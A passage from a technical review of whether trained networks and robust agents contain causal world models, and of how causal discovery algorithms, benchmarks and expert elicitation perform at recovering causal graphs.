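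The Othello results are more mixed than the orbit results. The table compares a transformer trained on Othello games with an identical one that started from random parameters. The first two rows show scores on the inductive bias probe, for which the researchers labeled each board by coin toss. The remaining rows show accuracy after fine-tuning on ordinary questions about the board.

| Measure | No training on games | Trained on games |
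|---|---|---|
| Same board, same answer (1 is perfect) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different boards, different answers (1 is perfect) | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more tiles? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| In which half does black have more tiles? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more tiles on the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Training on games did not improve the first score and lowered the second, yet it helped considerably with the ordinary questions. The network must have learned something about the board that carries over to new tasks. But when the labels were arbitrary, it did not extrapolate board by board.

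Vafa and colleagues found that part of the explanation is a shortcut, in which the network was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when their legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. Networks that the researchers fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got tiles wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves, which were all that the original training had rewarded.

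### What a robust agent must contain

While these experiments show what particular networks learned, Richens and Everitt ask what any learner must have learned if it copes well with change. They define an agent as any system that makes a decision from what it observes, including an image classifier. A utility function scores each decision given the state of the environment, and regret is how far the agent's expected utility falls below that of the best possible decision rule.

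The environment is a causal graphical model that includes all common causes. Each shift is either an intervention that applies some function to a variable's value, such as fixing or flipping it, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent is told which shift has taken place but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision does not affect the environment variables that matter for the utility, and that no single decision rule is best for every distribution of the environment.

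Under these conditions, they prove that if an agent has zero regret under all such shifts, its decisions determine the causal graph and the graph's probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. This holds for almost all environments, in the same sense of "almost" as in the causal hierarchy theorem. If the regret is at most some small δ, the decisions determine an approximate model. Errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

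The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Let X be whether a patient has an infection and Y whether the patient has a fever. The agent observes neither and guesses whether the patient has a fever, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Suppose an infection produces a fever with probability 0.8, and an outsider wants to find this number from the agent's guesses alone.

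The outsider describes a mixed intervention in which somebody infects the patient and, with probability 1 − q, also suppresses any fever. The probability of a fever is then 0.8q, so the best guess changes from "no fever" to "fever" when q passes 0.625. The outsider varies q, sees the guess change at 0.625, and calculates that the probability of a fever after infection alone is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

The outsider then repeats the procedure for patients kept free of infection, this time mixing in cases with an induced fever. Suppose this gives a probability of 0.3. Since this differs from the earlier 0.8, infection must affect fever. If fever caused infection instead, fixing infection would not change fever, and both procedures would have given the same probability.

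An imperfect agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may change its guess anywhere between q = 0.59 and q = 0.66, so the outsider can only place the probability between 0.76 and 0.84. The outsider would miss an arrow whose effect is smaller than this uncertainty.

By the theorem, a robust agent's decisions determine the causal graph, so the data it learned from, together with any assumptions built into the learner, must have determined the graph too. Richens and Everitt call this a hidden causal discovery problem. For two jointly normal variables, as in the earlier example, observations from one setting don't determine the direction of the arrow, so no training method can guarantee robustness to shifts in both variables. Unlabelled data from the new setting can help. For instance, if a shift in the labels also changes the distribution of the inputs, the labels must influence the inputs.

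The theorem applies only to agents with low regret under interventions on every variable of the environment, which nobody has shown for a large real system. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts must still have some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it. The theorem also does not establish how an agent stores this knowledge. A table listing the best decision for every possible shift would determine the causal model just as well as a network with an internal causal graph.

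### Agents with many goals

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues replaces changes in the environment with changes in the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the probability P of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and the action. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching a certain state, taking a certain action there and then returning, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Then one can calculate an estimate of every P from its choices, with an error of at most

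√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

This proof also relies on finding the point where the agent's choice switches. The outsider offers the agent a choice between two goals, both of which involve trying the same action 100 times. One requires a certain outcome to occur at most r times, and the other requires it to occur more than r times. If the outcome has a probability of 0.3, an optimal agent switches from the second goal to the first when r reaches about 30.

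With a δ of 0.1, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.105 for goals of 51 steps and 0.011 for goals of 5,001 steps. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound at 51 steps is 0.0067, almost seven times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard and still be badly wrong about rare events, which may include the accidents that matter most for safety.

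Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't have to contain such a model. It only has to pick the action most likely to succeed, and the probability of success can't be inferred from that choice.

A small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's bound guaranteed nothing. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had mastered. This is encouraging for agents that don't meet the assumptions, but it comes from one artificial environment, and nobody has proved a general result of this kind.

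An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle many goals than to handle many environments. Suppose the state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within a single time step. The probabilities of moving between states are almost always compatible with either X affecting Y or Y affecting X. An agent can plan for any goal with those probabilities alone, but it needs to know which variable affects the other if somebody may intervene on X or Y.

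### Agents that must work out where they are

Both theorems assume that somebody tells the agent which goal or shift applies. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), the agent knows its goal but has to infer from experience which environment it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and any nearly optimal agent is likely to pass through that state in both, then the agent's memory in that state must differ between them. Its memory need not differ between environments that require the same actions. Recovering the local transition probabilities requires the further assumption that the memory is rich enough to predict the value of a set of test goals.

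Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that ends in a fork. In one version of the environment, the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying them. Picking a branch at random would succeed half the time, but an agent without memory reached the right end in only 19 per cent of trials, often because it hesitated at the fork until time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded in 75 to 88 per cent. When the agents first arrived at the fork, a probe could not identify from their activations which version they were in. After they had tried a branch and come back, the probe was right at least 97 per cent of the time for agents with memory and 50 per cent for the one without.

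However, better performance did not go with a more readable model. Among the agents that had to infer the version, the most successful kept only its last few observations and actions. A decoder trained on its activations mispredicted the next state at the fork 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a less successful agent with a recurrent memory.

### Why the failures do not contradict the theorems

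The orbit network predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly without acquiring Newton's law, while Richens and Everitt prove that robust agents must contain a causal model. These results are compatible because the theorem applies only to agents that keep performing well under interventions. Vafa and colleagues tested the network's orbit predictions on undisturbed solar systems like those in its training data. An ellipse is enough to predict those orbits. If something pushed a planet off course, its old ellipse would no longer predict its path, but Newton's law still would, given the planet's new position and velocity. A network that predicted orbits well after every such push would have to contain more than ellipses.

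The two groups also use the term "world model" differently. Richens and colleagues use it to mean the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, so a network that predicts a planet's next position almost perfectly comes close to having one. Vafa and colleagues look for a description of the state, including masses and velocities, that the network also uses when it learns something new, and a learner can have the transition probabilities without such a description.

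To use the theorems as evidence that a particular network has learned the right structure, a developer would first have to show that the network meets the regret bound by testing it under the shifts in question. High accuracy on more data from the training distribution cannot establish this, as the orbit network shows.

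## How do causal learning methods find structure, and how well do they do?

A network trained to predict may learn a system's structure, but finding out whether it has takes a lot of work. A causal discovery algorithm outputs the structure directly, as a causal graph or a set of possible graphs that an engineer can check arrow by arrow. Observations alone don't determine the graph, so every such algorithm adds assumptions, and the main families of methods differ in which assumptions they add.

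### Deleting links: the PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses tests of independence. It assumes the causal Markov condition, faithfulness, a graph without cycles, and no hidden common causes.

Suppose a car club records four facts for each member on a winter morning: whether the battery is flat (B), whether the tank is empty (T), whether the car fails to start (S) and whether the driver is late for work (L). The true causal graph is B → S ← T and S → L. Neither fault prevents starting every time, and other faults can prevent it too.

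The algorithm is given none of this and starts by linking every pair of variables, which makes six links. It then tests each pair without holding anything else fixed, finds that battery and tank are independent, and deletes their link. Next it holds one variable fixed at a time. Battery and lateness are independent given S, because a flat battery makes the driver late only by stopping the car. The same is true of tank and lateness, so the algorithm deletes both links. That leaves three links, all to S. It deletes nothing more when it holds two variables fixed.

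Now the algorithm looks for directions. Battery and tank have no link but share the neighbour S, and they were independent without S held fixed. That is the pattern of a collider, so the arrows must be B → S ← T. Battery and lateness also share the neighbour S, but they became independent only once S was fixed, so S is not a collider between them. Since an arrow already runs from B into S, the last link must be S → L, and the graph is complete. (Not every graph works out so well. With only B, S and L, there would be no collider, and both links would remain without a direction.)

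A single wrong test can undo all of this. Suppose the test of battery against tank falsely shows dependence. The link between them stays, and no later test removes it, because fixing S or L makes the two faults dependent. Because battery and tank are now neighbours, the algorithm can no longer detect the collider, and it returns four links with no arrowheads. *Step-by-Step Causality* (Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists this spread of early errors among the known weaknesses of such methods, and adds that the output gives little guidance on which conclusions to trust.

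The FCI (fast causal inference) algorithm drops the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. Given correct tests on the same four variables, it would still return S → L. A flat battery predicts lateness, which it would not do if a hidden factor drove both S and L and there were no arrow between them. FCI would also rule out that failing to start causes a flat battery, but it could not tell whether the flat battery causes the failure or something else, like the car's age, causes both.

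### Scoring whole graphs

Score-based methods compare graphs by how well they fit the data as a whole. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

where n is the number of observations, k the number of free parameters in the graph's model, and L the highest likelihood that the model can give the data. Lower is better in this form. An extra arrow never makes the fit worse, so without the first term the graph with the most arrows would always win.

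In a linear model with normal noise, adding an arrow between two variables with correlation r lowers the second term by −n ln(1 − r²) and adds a penalty of ln(n) for the arrow's one parameter. If r is 0.1, the reduction with 500 observations is 5.0 and the penalty is 6.2, so the method leaves the arrow out. With 1,000 observations, the reduction is 10.1 and the penalty is 6.9, so the method includes it.

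To calculate a likelihood, the analyst has to assume a form for the mechanisms, whereas in PC this assumption depends on the choice of test. In the linear normal case, graphs in the same Markov equivalence class all get the same score, so the score can't be used to choose between their arrow directions. There are far too many graphs to score each one, so greedy equivalence search (GES) starts without arrows, repeatedly makes the addition that most improves the score until none helps, and then removes arrows in the same way. A variant called GIES also uses data from experiments.

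### Finding direction in the noise

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) determines the direction of causal links by assuming that the noise is not normally distributed. It also assumes linear mechanisms and no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, it returns one graph instead of a class of equivalent graphs.

In the earlier example, X and V are uniform between −1 and 1 and Y := X + V. A regression of Y on X leaves the remainder V, which is independent of X. A regression of X on Y has a slope of 0.5 and leaves X − 0.5Y, which equals 0.5(X − V). This remainder is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it, because its spread depends on Y. X is therefore the cause, since only the regression on X leaves an independent remainder.

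With more variables, a version called DirectLiNGAM regresses all the others on each variable in turn and looks for the one that is independent of the residuals. It puts that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its influence from the rest and repeats the search. The closer the noise is to a normal distribution, the weaker the evidence of causal direction and the more data the method needs.

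### NOTEARS and the leak in the benchmarks

Searching through separate graphs is slow. In 2018, Xun Zheng and colleagues turned the search into a problem of continuous optimisation, which neural-network software handles well. Their method, NOTEARS, adjusts the strengths of all possible arrows at once. It collects them in a matrix W, in which the entry in row k and column j is the effect of variable k on variable j, and minimises the squared error

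(1/n) ‖X − XW‖²

together with a penalty on unnecessary arrows. X is the table of data, with one row per observation. The difficulty is keeping out cycles, for which NOTEARS requires that

h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

where d is the number of variables and W ∘ W is W with every entry squared. The exponential adds up routes of every length through the graph, and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) picks out the routes that return to their starting point. For two variables with an arrow of strength a one way and b the other way, h is 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. Because h changes smoothly with W, an optimiser can gradually squeeze out the weaker of the two arrows.

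Using squared error also assumes that the variables' scales carry information about causal direction, although a change of units should not reverse a causal arrow. When X and Y have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, as before, both directions fit equally well. The graph X → Y has an error of 1 for X, which it cannot predict, plus 0.36 for Y, and the graph Y → X has the same total. If Y is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100. The error is then 1 + 36 = 37 for X → Y and 100 + 0.36 = 100.36 for Y → X, so the method selects X → Y. If X is recorded in millimetres instead, the method selects Y → X.

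NOTEARS had nevertheless done remarkably well in tests. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced this to the simulated data used in the tests. In such data, each effect inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect. They call the share of directed paths that lead from a lower to a higher variance "varsortability". A value of 0.5 is chance, and at 1, sorting the variables by variance gives the full causal order. In simulations with 10 to 50 variables and settings typical of the field, average varsortability was above 0.94.

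Reisach and colleagues then wrote a deliberately naive method, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and a related method called GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS and GOLEM no longer recovered the graph or even its equivalence class. In real measurements of signalling proteins in cells, varsortability was 0.57, and the advantage seen on raw simulated data did not appear.

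Rescaling doesn't fully fix such a benchmark. In a simulated chain, the variance each variable inherits from the previous one grows along the chain, while the noise added at each step stays about the same size, so correlations between neighbours get stronger. Rescaling doesn't change these correlations, so they can still be used to guess the causal direction better than chance. PC and DirectLiNGAM don't depend on the variables' units, so this criticism hardly applies to them, but it weakens any claim that a newer method beats them on simulated data.

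### Comparing environments

Invariant causal prediction, proposed by Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen, looks only for the direct causes of one target variable Y. It needs data from at least two environments. The idea is that a regression of Y on its direct causes should be the same in every environment, as long as nothing has changed the mechanism of Y.

In the earlier example of two hospitals, Y := 0.8X + V, and the variance of X is 1 in the first hospital and 4 in the second. We now add an effect of Y, Z := Y + W, where W is independent normal noise with variance 1. The method tries every set of predictors and checks whether the regression changes between hospitals.

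| Predictors of Y | First hospital | Second hospital | Unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | variance of Y is 1 | variance of Y is 2.92 | no |
| X | coefficient 0.80 | coefficient 0.80 | yes |
| Z | coefficient 0.50 | coefficient 0.74 | no |
| X and Z | coefficients 0.59 and 0.26 | coefficients 0.59 and 0.26 | yes |

Two sets pass, and the method returns only the variables that appear in every passing set, which here is just X. If each test has a significance level of 5 per cent, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that everything the method returns is a direct cause of Y.

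This guarantee requires that no hidden factor affects both Y and the predictors, and that no environment intervenes on Y. It also doesn't cover causes that the method misses. If the two hospitals had been identical, the empty set would have passed as well, and the method would have returned nothing. That is a sensible answer, but the method does not produce a complete graph.

### Two machines with known wiring

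All of these methods work when their assumptions hold and data are plentiful. Testing them on a real system requires the system's true causal graph, which is rarely known. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, therefore built two small computer-controlled laboratories whose physics they understand. One is a wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and several barometers. The other is a light tunnel with a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters, light sensors and a camera. They used the physics to draw up the causal graphs, then confirmed them with randomised experiments.

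GES used undisturbed data from the light tunnel, while a method called UT-IGSP used data from experiments, without information about which variable the experimenters had changed. Both found the strong, roughly linear effects of the lamp's colours on the sensors and on the electric current. Both did poorly on some weak extra lamps and on the filter angles.

Even a simple physical law can defeat such methods, as the filters show. The light that passes through both filters depends on cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles. If somebody sets both angles at random over the full circle, the brightness behind the filters is independent of each angle alone, although it depends on the two together. This violates faithfulness, so PC would delete the links between brightness and both angles in its first round, even if its tests never made a mistake.

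The result for time series was worse. Gamella and colleagues tested PCMCI+, a relative of PC for variables that influence one another with or without a delay, on data from the wind tunnel. PCMCI+ missed most of the arrows and did about as well as random guessing, even though it was designed for this kind of data and a wind tunnel with a few fans is much simpler than a power grid. This was one method on one data set, and Gamella and colleagues present their case studies as illustrations, not as a full benchmark.

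The results were better for the idea behind invariant causal prediction. When Gamella and colleagues predicted a light sensor's reading, the regression on its direct causes (the three lamp colours) was the most stable across interventions. This supports the principle, but they chose the causes from the known graph, so it is not evidence that the algorithm would have found them.

### Genes

Outside such machines, causal discovery has its best chance in cell biology, because laboratories can intervene on hundreds of genes one at a time. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used two public data sets of this kind, each measuring gene activity in about 163,000 single human cells. In most cells, the experimenters had used a technique called CRISPRi to reduce the activity of one chosen gene. They targeted 622 genes in one cell line and 383 in the other, and left about 11,000 cells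 in each data set as controls.

Nobody knows the true graph of these genes, so Chevalley and colleagues held out a fifth of the data and scored the predicted graphs in two ways. For each predicted arrow from gene A to gene B, they measured how far the activity of B shifts when A is turned down, and averaged these distances. For the second score, they drew pairs with no path from A to B in the graph and calculated the share in which turning down A still changed B, called the false omission rate. They also compared the graphs with databases of known interactions.

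Methods that used the experiments did no better overall than methods that used only the undisturbed cells. GIES ranked below GES on both data sets, although the main difference between them is that GIES also learns from the experiments. The same three methods took the top three places on both data sets, in different orders: DCDI-G, a descendant of NOTEARS that does use experiments; GRNBoost, which predicts each gene from all the others and uses no causal theory; and sortnregress, the naive method that Reisach and colleagues wrote to expose bad benchmarks. The high ranking of sortnregress suggests that variance carries some information about causal order in these cells.

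The methods did poorly partly because the problem is so large. Most of them could not handle all the genes at once within the 30 hours allowed, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into groups and ran the methods on each group. A gene outside a group can then be a hidden common cause of genes inside it, and several of the methods assume there are no hidden common causes. Genes also regulate one another in feedback loops, which most of the methods assume don't exist. The benchmark shows that the methods failed on this task in their current form, but it doesn't show how much of the failure came from weaknesses in the theory and how much from a shortage of computing power.

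*The CausalBench Challenge* (Chevalley, 2025) reports that the winning entries in a public competition on the same data improved significantly on the earlier methods. One of the best approaches from the competition, Mean Difference, is very simple. It draws an arrow from A to B if the average activity of B differs enough between cells in which A was turned down and control cells.

This amounts to reading off the results of the experiments. It cannot distinguish a direct effect of A on B from one that runs through a third gene. The CausalBench scores can't either, since an indirect effect also shifts the activity of B. A method that lists total effects is therefore likely to score well, but its score is little evidence that it has found the direct arrows that make up a causal graph.

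### Networks pretrained on simulated graphs

A newer family of methods replaces the search with training. AVICI, developed by Lars Lorch and colleagues, is a neural network trained on many simulated data sets, each paired with the graph that produced it. Given a new data set, it outputs a probability for every possible arrow. This approach adds the assumption that the new data resemble the simulations.

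In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) tested AVICI against five other methods on simulated and real cells. On simulated data, they scored each method from 0 to 1, combining the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and giving more weight to the first. The average scores below are for networks of ten genes, with each gene turned down in some cells and no measurement noise.

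| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AVICI | pretrained network | 0.92 |
| DCDI | continuous optimisation | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | compares averages | 0.80 |
| GIES | greedy search with BIC | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | predicts genes from one another | 0.53 |

The averages come from only five simulated data sets and have standard errors of around 0.1, so the ranking of the top methods is uncertain. But every method that used the experiments beat the one that didn't. Theory predicts this result, though CausalBench had not found it.

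The advantage shrank when Sprengel and Velten added realistic measurement noise. Real instruments count only some of the molecules in a cell and often record a zero for a gene that is active. With this noise, GIES did best on networks of ten genes. On networks of 40 genes, where AVICI had done well with clean data, Mean Difference did best. A second version of AVICI, pretrained on noisy simulations of genes, about matched its developers' reported results on the small networks but did worse than reported on the larger ones.

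The real test used melanoma cells in which experimenters had disabled one gene at a time. Quality control left 221 of these genes. On a first set of 40 genes with especially good data, the two most similar predicted graphs shared 28 per cent of the arrows that appeared in either, and both came from variants of DCDI. On all 221 genes, no two methods that could run at that size produced graphs that overlapped by more than 4.8 per cent, so at most one of those graphs can be close to the truth.

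Mean Difference generally scored highest on the real cells, again judged by the effects of the experiments. AVICI's gene version usually came second among the 40 well-measured genes but scored closer to chance on random sets of genes. Around STAT1, a well-studied gene, most methods found some of the targets known from the literature, but GIES and GRNBoost2 reversed the direction of several of those links. Sprengel and Velten say AVICI's main challenge is its performance on data unlike its training data. A pretrained causal learner thus seems to have the same weakness as other statistical learners, but at the level of whole systems, because it trains on simulated systems and the real cell comes from a different distribution.

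Researchers have also used pretrained networks to predict the results of experiments that haven't been run. A large perturbation model predicts how a cell would respond to turning down a gene, and a causal discovery method treats these predictions as extra data. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that this significantly lowered the false omission rate of methods that had done best in the CausalBench competition.

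In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, however, Alwani and Wang passed the predictions of four other such models through four causal discovery algorithms. They found that the predicted effects were too large and made the recovered networks worse. Both findings can be right, since they concern different models. But the false omission rate counts only missed effects, so a method can lower it by drawing more arrows, including false ones, and exaggerated effects would encourage a method to draw more. Predicted experiments are a poor substitute for real ones until somebody shows that the added arrows are correct.

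### When the variables are hidden in images

In the methods so far, someone tells the algorithm what the variables are. A car's camera produces millions of pixel values, but the causes of events on the road are things like a pedestrian's position or the wetness of the surface, not pixels. Causal representation learning tries to recover such variables from the raw data, together with the graph that connects them.

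In general this is impossible without further assumptions, as Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 for the simpler case of hidden factors that are independent of one another. Suppose two such factors, Z₁ and Z₂, are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that some function turns them into an image. Now define

A = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and B = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

A and B are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Since one can calculate Z₁ and Z₂ from A and B, another function turns A and B into the same images with the same probabilities. If Z₁ is the brightness of a lamp and Z₂ the angle of a filter, A and B are each a mixture of brightness and angle. No number of images can show that Z₁ and Z₂ are a more natural description than A and B. The proof extends this to factors with other distributions, so choosing a different distribution does not help by itself.

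Interventions can distinguish the two descriptions. Turning up the lamp changes only Z₁ in one description, but both A and B in the other. Most methods therefore rely on extra data, such as images from several environments with a different factor disturbed in each, or several sensors that record overlapping sets of factors. Others use sequences over time, with labels for what was changed at each step. For each of these settings, theorems guarantee recovery given enough data and the right form of model.

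In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested one method of each kind in the light tunnel. The hidden factors were the lamp's three colour settings and the two filter angles. They set all five themselves, so they knew the right answer. They also built a simulator that produces similar images without noise, to separate the effect of the real camera from other difficulties.

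The method that compares environments received 60,000 images, 10,000 with no intervention and 10,000 for each factor that was intervened on. On simulated images, the factors it found had a mean correlation of 0.89 with the true ones. On real images this fell to 0.29, and the method returned a very different graph each time the researchers restarted it from new random values. Its theory assumes that the factors exactly determine the image, but in the tunnel the lamp flickers about 2,000 times a second and the camera, like any real camera, adds noise, so the same settings never give quite the same picture. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to such noise.

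The method for time sequences failed on both kinds of image. The factors it learned explained on average only 9 per cent of the variance in the true factors with real images and 12 per cent with simulated ones, even though the researchers specified at every step which factor had changed. Noise cannot be the main reason for this failure. The researchers searched widely for good settings and reproduced results from the original papers, but could not rule out that a different network design or more data would have helped.

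These failures are more informative than most because the task was so easy. A method that fails on five known factors in a closed box will probably fail on a street too, though success in the box would have been little evidence that it could work on a street. The experimenters chose how the five factors depended on one another, so they tested only the step from factors to images and not the assumptions about causal relations in nature.

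The method that combines several sensors had the most puzzling result. It recovered the lamp's colours from the images and the light sensors, but not the filter angles, although one of the other sensors measured each angle almost perfectly. An ordinary network with the same architecture learned to read the angles reliably from the images when trained with the true angles as labels, so the images do contain that information.

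## How reliable are experts, and can language models stand in for them?

The labels for the light tunnel's images came from people who already knew which variables mattered. Choosing the variables is often the first thing experts contribute to a model. They can also rule out causal arrows (a patient's blood pressure doesn't change their year of birth), order variables in time, write equations, and state limits, such as the current at which a power line overheats.

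Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a missing arrow means that the direct effect is exactly zero, while an arrow only allows for a direct effect, which may be tiny. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, a review of applied health research, found a median of 12 variables and 29 arrows in published graphs. A graph of that size leaves 37 of its 66 pairs without an arrow, so whoever draws it should be ready to defend 37 claims of no direct effect. The published graphs contained between 12 and 100 per cent of the possible arrows. Some of that variation must come from the subject matter, but some probably comes from different habits about when to leave an arrow out.

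### What it costs to write knowledge down

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers who wanted expert knowledge in a computer usually built an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University to choose antibiotics, had around 500 rules. To get them, programmers asked doctors how they would handle a case, wrote a rule, tested the program on more cases and went back to the doctors when its advice was wrong. Edward Feigenbaum, whose group at Stanford built several such systems, called knowledge acquisition a bottleneck.

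Rules also had to be updated after they were written. The Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called XCON to configure customers' computer orders. By 1987, XCON had about 6,200 rules, and engineers had to change roughly half of them every year as the products changed.

MYCIN's evaluation also showed how much experts can disagree. In a blinded trial published in 1979, eight outside specialists judged prescriptions for ten patients with meningitis. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five leading Stanford specialists who treated the same cases on paper. MYCIN scored higher than all five, but the judges rejected more than a third of each specialist's prescriptions.

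A causal graph takes less work to write down than a set of rules because it leaves out the details of each effect. But the number of pairs to consider grows with the square of the number of variables. At two minutes per pair, an expert would need almost eight hours for the 231 pairs among 22 variables, and about 2,600 hours for the 77,421 pairs among 394 variables.

### From interviews to a graph

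*Building causal models in pain research* demonstrates a structured way of doing this. Its example is how executive functioning (mental skills such as planning and switching attention) relates to changes between states of pain. The knowledge comes from published studies, a group of researchers, and a group of people who live with chronic pain. Each source yields its own graph before the graphs are combined.

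The work has four phases. The researchers and the patients go through the first two in separate workshops. During brainstorming, the organisers collect ideas from each person separately, which stops the first speaker from steering everybody else. During refinement, each group discusses its ideas until it agrees on one graph. In the exposition phase, the researchers comment on the patients' graph and on the graph from the literature. Reconciliation then combines features of all three graphs into a final one. Only the researchers give feedback in the third phase, so the patients have less influence on the result than the separate workshops might suggest.

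Building a causal graph from published studies also requires a procedure, and *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)* describes one. Reviewers first draw the graph implied by each study's conclusions. They then assess whether each arrow is credible as a causal claim and enter it in an index. Finally, they combine arrows from the index into one graph. They log their decisions throughout so that later readers can look up why an arrow is there.

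Few published graphs come with such a record. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 graphs from 66 studies. The researchers who drew them specified no evidence for the arrows in 50 of the graphs, and reported involving experts for only 11. In 54 per cent of cases, the statistical analysis did not match the graph. Some mismatches were unavoidable because the researchers lacked data on a variable that the graph required, but in 23 cases they adjusted for variables that the graph gave them no reason to adjust for.

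### Scoring and pooling judgements

A group that talks until it agrees produces one answer, but an outsider cannot tell whose judgement deserved the most weight. For numerical quantities, such as failure rates, risk analysts often use a scoring method developed by Roger Cooke. The analyst first asks each expert some test questions with known answers. For each one, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time, with 5 per cent left over at either end. Over ten questions, the truth should then fall below the range 0.5 times on average, in its lower part 4.5 times, in its upper part 4.5 times and above it 0.5 times. The analyst compares these expected shares pᵢ with the observed shares sᵢ:

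I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an I at least this large by chance. For N questions, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose ranges contained all ten answers, five on each side of the median, scores 0.55. An overconfident expert with three answers below the ranges, three above them and two on each side of the median within them scores 0.002. To get an expert's weight, the analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, since otherwise an expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ones. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 300 times the weight of the second.

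The corresponding method for arrows is a weighted vote. Suppose experts answer yes or no to whether an arrow exists, and their errors are independent. The best weight for each expert is ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the probability that the expert is right. One expert who is right 90 per cent of the time narrowly outvotes five who are right 60 per cent of the time, with a weight of 2.20 against their combined 2.03. In most fields, though, the analyst has no verified set of causal arrows to test experts against and has to estimate a from how far they agree with one another, which favours experts who share the majority's mistakes.

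Voting on each arrow separately can also produce an invalid graph. Suppose one expert draws A → B → C, a second draws B → C → A, and a third draws C → A → B. Each of the arrows A → B, B → C and C → A gets two votes out of three, so the majority's graph is a cycle, although no expert drew one. *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures* (2011) pools conditional independences instead of arrows and keeps only those that every expert's graph implies. The three graphs here have no independence in common, so the consensus graph links every pair of variables. This avoids assuming any independence that an expert's graph doesn't imply, but it also means the consensus graph rules nothing out.

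Experts sometimes seem to disagree only because one has thought of more variables than another. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) gives formal conditions for merging their models. Roughly, one model extends another's account of a variable if both describe its causes in the same way as far as their shared variables go. In the paper's example of real disagreement, an aid agency consults two experts on famine. One thinks that political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields, while the other thinks that it also causes famine directly. Neither account of famine extends the other, so merging can't settle the disagreement. Data might settle it, because if the first expert is right and there are no hidden common causes, conflict and famine are independent once the yield is known.

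### Comparing experts' graphs with data

Anne Petersen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between expert knowledge and causal discovery in *Constructing Causal Life-Course Models* (2023). Two experts drew a causal graph from existing theory and earlier studies, and a version of the PC algorithm that respects time order produced another from records of Danish men born in 1953. The algorithm recovered some but not all of the experts' arrows, and did especially well on those the experts were highly confident about. This is mildly reassuring about the experts' confidence, but it may just reflect that strong effects are easier both for people to notice and for tests to detect.

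*Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (Larsen, Ekstrøm and Petersen, 2025) repeated the comparison with a version of GES, on data from 3,145 men. The experts' graph has 22 variables in five periods of life and 30 arrows. When the researchers tuned the algorithm to return 30 links as well, 10 of them matched the experts'. The earlier algorithm had also matched 10, but with a different set of links overall. Thirty links placed at random would match about four on average, and Larsen and colleagues put the probability of matching 10 or more by chance at 0.002. The agreement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but two thirds of the links in each graph do not appear in the other.

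The algorithm also agreed with the experts on the direction of 8 of the 10 shared links. This adds little evidence, since most of those links run between different periods of life and the algorithm already had the time order. With its standard settings, it returned 55 links, of which 13 matched. One of the unmatched links had a baby's birth weight influencing whether the mother smoked at the time of the birth, which an expert could quickly have ruled out.

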